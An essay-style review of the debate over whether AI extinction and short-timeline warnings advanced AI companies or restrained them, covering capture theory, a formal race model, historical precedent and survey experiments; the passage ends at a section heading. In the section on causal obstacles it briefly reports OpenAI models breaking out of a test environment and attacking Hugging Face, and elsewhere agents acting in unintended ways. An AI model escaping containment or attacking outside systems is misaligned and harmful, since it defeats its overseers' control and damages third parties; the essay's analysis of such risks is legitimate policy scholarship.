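# Effects of AI safety advocacy and short-timeline warnings on policy and on AI companies

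## The competing claims and how they can be tested

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade the public, companies or governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2014, much of it has consisted of public warnings. An extinction warning is a claim that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. A short-timeline warning is a claim that AI able to match or exceed people at most tasks, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is likely within a few years. Many speakers give both warnings, but a speaker can give one without the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the extinction argument, has spoken against putting dates on it.

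Critics argue that the warnings backfired. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that campaigners first convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and are now convincing governments. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it. The critics want different policies. Landau-Taylor thinks most proposals to regulate AI would cripple a useful technology, while Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, want firmer rules aimed at harms that AI already causes. Defenders answer that the warnings led to safety work and laws that would not otherwise exist, or that profit, rivalry and technical progress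 would have driven events anyway.

Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from what effects they have, because a true or false warning can lead to a good law or start a race between AI companies.

### Who gives the warnings

The warnings come from outside campaigners, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Pause AI, and from academics, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Company leaders have also warned for as long as the companies have existed. Shane Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Employees give warnings too, sometimes when they resign. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that his company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able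 to control".

Listeners have to ask what a speaker gains from a warning, and a company leader who warns about AI is also describing his own product. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He means this as ridicule, but the comparison can be read in two ways. Ford would lose sales. If an AI company does not, either buyers and investors take danger as a sign of power, or the company's leaders believe their warnings and accept some harm to the business from giving them. The timing of a warning can add to the suspicion that it is self-interested. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development only days after filing confidentially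 to go public, and critics have long accused it of "doom marketing".

An employee who resigns has less financial reason to promote the company, but may still have some. Leicht observes in *The Flood* that many employees who care about AI safety are about to become very rich as their companies go public, and may spend the money on politics. The same person can therefore own part of an AI company and pay for a campaign to regulate it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded FLI, invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Anyone who makes a claim about how safety advocates affected AI companies has to specify which of the two groups he is counted in.

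### A short chronology

Torres and Landau-Taylor supply most of the dates before 2023, and nobody seriously disputes them.

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on how a machine more capable than humans could end human control of the future; Tallinn and others found FLI.
- 2015: Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever sign an open letter on AI safety at an FLI conference, and months later are among the founders of OpenAI.
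- 2021: Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- March 2023: An FLI open letter asks all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a campaigning and research group, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign.
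- April 2025: Forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, publish *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027.
- January 2026: Amodei writes that world-transforming AI could be two years away, as told in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development deliberately.
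- September 2026: After Coxon's resignation, Amodei calls for a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies agree.

### Five claims

The debate over the warnings covers at least five possible effects, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. People on both sides tend to argue about them as if they were a single effect.

The founding claim is that warnings helped to create the frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable general-purpose models. Torres's main evidence is the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2006. Legg and his future co-founder Demis Hassabis gave talks there in 2010. Hassabis then asked the investor Peter Thiel for money, and Thiel put in $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Letters or pitch documents from the time, in which founders or funders give the danger of AI as a reason to act, would support the claim. So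 would proof that other investors had turned the founders away. The claim would be weaker if the founders had already settled on the project and could have found the money elsewhere. Torres writes that without the summit DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did". The anecdote is consistent with both possibilities, but helping a company start, say, two years earlier is a far smaller effect than making the difference to whether it starts at all.

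The access claim is that warnings gave AI companies policy access, meaning the chance to put their case to decision-makers through meetings, testimony, advisory seats or joint programmes. Invitations that cite the warnings would support this claim, as would a finding that companies whose leaders warned got more meetings than others of similar size. Evidence that companies whose leaders did not warn got just as many meetings, or that meetings were already frequent before the warnings, would weaken it. Access can also come through staff. Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp say this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". The placement does demonstrate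 a channel, but it does not by itself show whether Heinrich did anything he would not have done anyway.

That further step is policy influence, meaning a change in a government decision that would not have happened without the actor's efforts. The influence claim is that companies turned access into policy that favours them. Its harshest version is the charge of regulatory capture, a policy outcome that serves the industry at the public's expense and results from the industry's influence. The best support would be documents showing that officials held one position, a company asked in writing for another, and the next draft adopted the company's wording. Refusals count against the claim. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown that the heads of the leading companies had endorsed in September 2026. Few people have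 better access than those company heads. Agenda-setting, in which an actor shapes which problems and solutions officials consider at all, is harder to detect because no draft ever needs changing.

The adoption claim is that the warnings led governments and armed forces to adopt AI sooner. Casey Mock made it in March 2026, when Anthropic was resisting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. His essay, which *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes at length, compares Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a child raised on McDonald's commercials who finally drives past a McDonald's. Marcus agrees in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and puts much of the blame on the short timelines. Procurement memos or testimony in which officials cite the coming of AGI as their reason to buy would support the claim. Military AI programmes that predate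 the warnings, or that were justified by cost and speed alone, would count against it.

Landau-Taylor predicted the military's interest in January 2025, over a year before Mock wrote, which counts in his favor. But he based the prediction on a century in which the US government turned every technology it thought important to military ends. Given that record, the Pentagon might have wanted these models as soon as it saw them work, even without the warnings. The effect of extinction warnings is also hard to separate from that of race framing, which presents AI as a contest that one's country must win. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) blames both "existential" risk and a supposed arms race with China for the military's acceptance of lower safety standards. Race framing does not depend on fear of extinction, so if officials cite only China, the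 extinction warnings may not have influenced them.

Lastly, the restraint claim is that warnings led to binding rules or to companies holding back. A law with penalties would support it if the law's sponsors drew on the warnings, as would a release that a company delayed even though the delay put it at a real disadvantage. Lapsed promises would count against it, as would laws passed because of other harms, such as deepfakes. How long the restraint lasts also matters. Lawfare describes the G7 governments as growing more concerned with AI safety and then scaling this back in favour of talk about prosperity. Restraint can also owe little to the warnings. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in 2026, but The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down* links the pause to AI agents that had behaved in unintended ways.

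Several of these claims can be true at once, and one event can support two of them. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders. A safety campaigner could call that restraint, and Mock could call it a government trying to take control of a technology it had heard described as all-powerful, without either being obviously wrong.

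The distraction hypothesis, a charge separate from the five, is that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Because it concerns attention, experiments can test it more directly than they can test claims about laws.

### Three obstacles to showing cause

Each of the five claims compares what happened with what would have happened had nobody given the warnings. Nobody can observe that world, so people have to imagine it, and their verdict depends on what they imagine. Torres finds it plausible that without the "doomers" there would be no AGI race at all. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* instead describes a world in which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop language models years later as dull business software. Progress then comes faster, with hardly any safety work done. The piece concedes that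 "none of this is evidence", and Torres's version isn't evidence either. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj blames safety-minded researchers for methods that made today's chatbots possible, but admits that perhaps it would all have happened anyway.

Warnings can also be compared with calmer warnings, rather than with silence. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that sensational voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. He is implicitly comparing them with calmer voices, so someone could agree with him entirely and still think that the warnings as a whole did good.

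The next obstacle is that rising AI capability may cause both the warnings and the policy. If every jump in what the models can do alarms researchers and also gives officials something new to regulate or buy, warnings and policies will rise together even if no official reads a warning. Amodei's change of mind fits this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world. He changed his mind because progress had sped up since the summer and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The models' progress, the attack and the warnings would all be possible causes of a law passed that autumn.

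Comparing places helps somewhat, because governments everywhere face roughly the same models, so capability alone cannot explain why their policies differ. But causes can depend on one another. *Will there be warning shots*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if an AI disaster did lead to restraint, it would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. Otherwise, it says, the labs could present the disaster as a reason to build better AI. If that is right, neither the warnings nor the disaster would have been enough to produce a law alone, so there is no way to say what share of the law is due to each.

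Reverse causation is the remaining obstacle, because governments may invite companies when they already care about AI. Albareda, Van Acoleyen and Coen, who studied meetings between interest groups and EU officials, assume that a meeting depends on information and legitimacy that both sides seek and offer. An official who has begun to worry about AI needs someone who understands the newest models, and most such people work for the companies that build them. Heinrich, for example, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the fellow arrived in his office. Dates can settle only some of these questions, because a company may start to warn when it sees that officials are about to take an interest.

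### What each kind of evidence can establish

Survey experiments give the strongest evidence of causation because researchers randomly assign who reads a warning. However, they show only a change in people's answers soon afterwards, not in what a government does. A case study of a single law or contract can trace how a request shaped a decision, if the drafts and letters survive, but its findings apply only to that decision. Before-and-after comparisons cover more events and can rule out a supposed cause that came too late, but anything else that happened in the same weeks could also explain the change. Company histories can establish who met whom and what motives founders gave, though founders often gave them years later, with their reputations at stake. Interviews, hearing lists and lobbying records are good evidence of access and stated positions, but seldom of influence.

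Essays and readings of texts rank last as evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto each from people who fear AI will cause human extinction, people who want AI development to go faster, and scholars of AI's present harms. It concludes that such stories could narrow the options governments consider, but a comparison of three manifestos cannot show that this has happened in any government.

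## How warnings could help or restrain AI companies in theory

Warnings affect AI companies only through people, such as investors who provide money or officials who write rules. Critics and defenders disagree about whom the warnings influence and in which direction. Most of their arguments predate the debate over AI, and several come from the economics of regulation.

### Danger as an advertisement

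Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts what sellers claim about a product's power and only turns the promise into a threat. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about his essay, applied the term to talk of AI that fires every nuclear weapon or turns everyone into paperclips. The argument behind it is short:

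1. Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for a technology they believe to be powerful, and do not expect to suffer the harm themselves.
3. Extinction warnings therefore bring AI companies money.

The burning pickup trucks in Newport's example would not help Ford sell trucks, because the buyer would be the one in danger. But the danger from AI is remote and shared by everyone, while its power looks like something a customer can rent. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* held that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes and attacks the editorial.

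In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, offers a variant in which the reward is status. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An engineer who says his work might end the world also implies that it matters, without sounding boastful.

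*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), gives the most careful answer. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group has a stake in the question. They divide the distraction hypothesis into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies that steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians who legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

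They grant that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise, and offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT excited investors and also alarmed many other people. That plausibly explains why investors became interested in AI, but not whether those already interested paid more for a company because its chief executive had called AI a threat to humanity. Finding that out would require investors' own records or an experiment with different pitches.

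Another of their observations is stronger evidence against the advertising theory. In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US securities regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling authorities about safety risks. A company that thought danger was good publicity would have little reason to do this. Vinsel's side could answer that companies like vague talk about a future superintelligence but dislike specific reports about their recent products. That reply is sensible, but it narrows the theory a lot, since many warnings from researchers and employees are specific.

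Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates for years while playing down the dangers of what they sold, so executives can evidently gain prominence without frightening people. The comparison fits Google better than Anthropic, which was two years old in 2023 and had no long-established power to draw on.

Their argument is weakest on politicians. They note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, and they count the veto as evidence that extinction talk does not influence legislation. But the legislature had to pass the bill before Newsom could veto it, which is some evidence that the warnings reached lawmakers, though the veto suggests they did not persuade everyone. Overall, the group concludes that the distraction charge is largely unsupported,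 which fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi that *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites. On hype and access for executives, the group finds only that nobody has shown a causal link, so both remain possible.

### Rules that incumbents can afford

A warning that leads to a law may still leave the biggest companies better off. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this idea its usual name, "bootleggers and Baptists", in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. His article of that title describes how he joined the government in 1976 expecting businesses to oppose costly rules, but met industry representatives who feared that economists like him might get those rules abolished.

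His explanation uses the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that a lasting rule needs both groups, because politicians want a moral reason they can give in public and also want the money that profiteers can supply. It also argues that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, since they would have supported a ban on selling liquor on Sundays but never one on drinking it.

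His best example is from 1977, when Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Eastern high-sulphur coal interests did too, because the rule removed the advantage of cleaner western coal.

Andreessen applies the theory to AI. In his account, sincere people believe that AI could kill everyone and ask for rules. The heads of large AI companies support the rules because barriers to entry would protect them from start-ups and from developers who give their models away. He argues that the sincere people are naive, so the executives get what they want, a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

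Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, as proof that bootleggers win. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks are now much larger. But the law did not necessarily cause that growth. JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, two years before the law passed. Andreessen is also careless about who counts as a bootlegger. He includes people whose universities or think tanks pay them to attack AI. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links given as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Andreessen does not discuss the fact that he himself would profit if his start-ups faced no rules.

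Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, replies that a safety rule is not always capture and that challengers to the big companies also ask governments to intervene. Yandle's work can help judge individual cases, because he lists signs that bootleggers have shaped a law, such as stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms, or a requirement to use a particular technique instead of a target. A licence to train AI models that went automatically to companies already training them would fit the pattern. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would not, at least on this point, because its burden fell on the largest models, and Newsom objected partly that it overlooked smaller ones.

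The theory also depends on companies wanting regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports that the experts interviewed for the study feared mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. If companies want that outcome, the people giving the warnings make it harder to achieve.

A broader version of the capture argument applies even when no bootlegger has a plan. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that almost any statute written for a new technology will protect the largest firms, because each of them gains a great deal from shaping it while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over. He cites the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Yandle likewise notes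 that an industry with a national market cannot build a cartel around the decisions of judges. Courts mostly compensate people after the harm, which may well suit a person whom a chatbot has defamed, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Someone could therefore accept all of Dickinson's economics and still reject his remedy for extinction risk.

### Safety techniques in place of law

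Warnings also create demand for safety research, much of which AI companies produce. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use this research to resist regulation, either by avoiding existing law or by changing what the law will be, a distinction they borrow from the legal scholar Tim Wu. For example, training a model on synthetic (computer-generated) data can be a way to avoid existing law if it lets a company get around rules about people's consent.

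Testing AI models for dangerous abilities falls on the other side of Wu's distinction. The argument here is that lawmakers cannot regulate a danger nobody can measure, so they should wait while the companies' voluntary standards fill the gap. The companies develop most of the measurements, and they describe the science as young. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's Amodei, who wrote in 2024 about the California bill that the "nascency" of such testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had used the word "nascent" in a submission to the US government and had suggested that the government focus on improving the tests.

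One objection is that the science really was young, and that a law requiring tests has no effect until somebody has built a test. Yew and Judge accept much of this. They argue only that a technique can protect people and hold off a law at the same time. That makes stalling hard to prove, since a stalling company and a sincere one will both say "too early", and both may be right about the science. A better sign of sincerity would be whether a company says what evidence would make it accept binding rules, and then accepts them once that evidence arrives.

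### A low bar for catastrophe

Price, a philosopher, defends the warnings with an ordinary principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Human extinction is about as bad as a failure can be, and many leading AI scientists think it possible. By this reasoning, officials should act on the warnings without waiting for proof, and anyone who dismisses them must meet a very high standard.

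Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers thought the real risk was closer to one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a crude upper bound on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which he estimates has one serious accident in 10 million flights.

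If officials reasoned like this, the warnings would restrain the companies even while most experts remained unsure. Critics object that a big enough imagined disaster could then justify blocking anything. Price replies that this problem concerns tiny probabilities, and the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A more awkward problem for policy is that the principle covers every catastrophe, including defeat by a rival power. An official who sees a modest chance that China could use AI to dominate the world permanently can appeal to the same low threshold of probability to demand faster development. The principle gives no guidance on what to do when reducing one danger increases the other.

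### The race as an argument

In its simplest form, race framing is the argument that a country should remove safety rules because they slow its developers down while a rival is close behind, and whoever wins the race will keep the advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that governments and companies are making it together. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The following month, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

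Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, cautioned in 2018 that talk of a race carried its own risks, because competitors who believe they are in one may cut corners on safety. Abiri accepts that the race exists but denies that deregulation helps anyone win it. He argues that leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules do not slow companies down much, and credits environmental standards with helping the carmakers Tesla and BYD. In his view, every country that drops its safeguards raises the risk of bioweapons and uncontrollable AI for all countries.

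His evidence on leads is weaker than he thinks. A lead that lasts only months is less worth winning, but a government that sees its rival so close behind may hurry even more. The argument about delay is more promising, since a country that can be careful without slowing down has nothing to sacrifice. But an analogy with cars cannot show that care causes no delay, because months of testing before a release might lose an AI company its lead even if emission standards never hurt Tesla.

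Abiri himself warns of extinction in his article. The last chapter is about AI that nobody can control, and he uses this danger to argue for more regulation. Extinction warnings and race framing can therefore support opposite policies, but both imply that AI will be powerful enough to decide the future. This belief may lead an engineer to want to slow down and a general to want to build such AI first.

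### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such rivals would behave if they were rational. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is the loss it feels when a rival wins.

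Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a little less than s − D. It then succeeds with probability s − D, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at s(1 − e). The follower will overtake if

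s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the most safety it can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With a lead (D) of 0.1 and an enmity (e) of 0.2, the leader takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower never wins, but its presence makes the leader take fewer precautions.

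The model also bears on the founding claim, because adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. If enmity is 1 and teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 0.9, the risk is 70% with two teams and 85% with five. Warnings that inspired somebody to found another frontier company would therefore increase the risk, other things being equal. The risk with two teams falls to 55% if neither knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, so a short-timeline warning that reveals how close a company has come to AGI might add to the danger just by informing its rivals.

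Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the true risk. Warnings are meant to change what people believe about it, so the model needs another quantity to represent them. The extension that follows is not in their paper. Let k be the fraction of the true risk that the teams believe in. When the real chance of disaster is 1 − s, they think it is k(1 − s). Overtaking now seems to the follower to be worth 1 − k(1 − s + D), and holding back (1 − e)(1 − k(1 − s)). The two are equal when

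s = D/e − (1 − k)/k.

If k is 1, this is the original result. The leader's safety cannot exceed 1, and it need never fall below D, because the follower cannot take fewer than zero precautions. For a lead of 0.1 the formula gives these results:

| Belief in the danger (k) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 61% |
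| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 80% |

A warning that raises belief in the danger from 0.9 to 1 cuts the risk from about 61% to 50%. But if it also persuades the teams that a rival's victory would be terrible, and enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk climbs to 80%. A rise in enmity to about 0.26 is enough to cancel the benefit. Warnings may also achieve nothing if belief stays below about 0.71, because the leading team keeps the same minimum level of safety at any belief below that point.

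The effect of a warning therefore depends as much on what it claims as on how many people believe it. Many speakers say in the same speech both that nobody can control this technology, which raises k, and that whoever builds it first will rule the world, which raises e.

Nobody has measured k or e for a real company, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of an effect. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would feel more enmity towards some rivals than others and would know one another's abilities only roughly. The teams in the model cannot stop or sign a treaty, although the paper recommends building trust and merging projects to reduce enmity. The model also has no government, which a reader proposed adding in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong. Another suggestion in that discussion is that an AI may have to be fairly safe to work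 at all. If so, precautions would not always slow a team down, a claim that Abiri's argument needs but Abiri has not shown. The only harm from delay in the model is losing the race, so exaggerated fear, with k above 1, appears purely beneficial. The model also leaves out investors and customers, so it cannot show whether describing AI as dangerous helps a company attract them.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

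The most often cited precedent is a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard mostly drafted and Albert Einstein signed. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In the model's terms, this was a message about a rival, with nothing about an American bomb being dangerous to Americans. In the usual account, this warning from frightened scientists led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

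Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which approved $6,000 for chain-reaction experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi. More money followed in 1940, but the American effort stayed small and slow for two years.

A British report sped up the American atomic bomb programme. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare isotope uranium-235 than others had assumed. The British government formed a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check their calculation. The committee reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The science administrator Vannevar Bush took these conclusions on 9 October 1941 to Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor.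 The programme eventually cost about $2 billion.

Einstein warned Roosevelt in his letter that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be pursuing one. Roosevelt spent heavily only after the MAUD report, which estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and when one could be ready. This counts against the idea that an alarming letter is enough to start an arms race, but it doesn't show that alarm was irrelevant. Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, and said so in the memorandum that set out their calculation. Einstein's letter may have brought forward some of the American experiments, but the British would have done their calculations without it.

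Germany, the rival, was never close to building a bomb. In 1942 its army decided a bomb was too far off to affect the war and gave up on it, while the American programme kept growing.

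## Survey experiments on extinction and short-timeline warnings

Warnings about AI can make people fear the technology or fear that a rival will win. Researchers have looked for both reactions in members of the public, because they are much easier to recruit than the heads of AI companies.

Survey experiments usually show a message to a randomly chosen group of participants and then ask everyone the same questions. Researchers can't observe how the same person would answer both with and without the message, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their politics, earlier worries and traits nobody thought to measure. The difference between the groups' average answers therefore estimates the average effect of the message. Comparing people who chose to read about extinction with people who did not would not reliably estimate this effect, because the readers were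 probably more worried to begin with.

A change in public opinion can affect policy only if it lasts beyond the survey, people care enough to vote or complain because of it, and a politician responds. Companies and campaigners can also persuade officials directly, so a message that doesn't change public opinion may still influence policy.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

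Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and the third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have if it happened.

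The two researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they put them on record before collecting the data. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With 69 tests, three or four would pass by luck even if no headline affected anybody. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also give adjusted p-values, which correct for the number of tests. The extinction headlines had these effects:

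| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
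| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was significant. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

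The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. Hoes and Gilardi report this fall in their text, but their title does not reflect it. They ran Study 3 partly to check the earlier results, and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Participants in Study 3 also rated all the statements about each kind of outcome, instead of just one as in Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British but none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not have detected any difference between British and American readers.

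A larger difficulty is that critics who talk about distraction usually mean that attention is scarce, whereas participants in these experiments can rate every danger nine out of ten and never have to choose between them. The experiments are good evidence against a psychological version of the hypothesis, in which fear of extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. They do not test whether editors, funders and lawmakers, who have limited space, money and time, drop other issues when they take up extinction. Testing that would require counting articles, grants and bills.

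Participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if one occurred, about as high as that of immediate harms. Taken literally, this makes little sense. Perhaps they found the catastrophe too far-fetched to imagine. Whatever the reason, the result is a problem for Price's argument that a danger as grave as extinction deserves action even at low probability, because people will only reason that way if they regard extinction as much worse than the other harms listed.

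In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour messages about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations involved, singles out jobs and children in its summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. The research group includes people from a communications agency and from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they were choosing a campaign message as well as studying one. Their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely than catastrophe, but a message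 can worry people without leading them to act.

### Job losses and the date of their arrival

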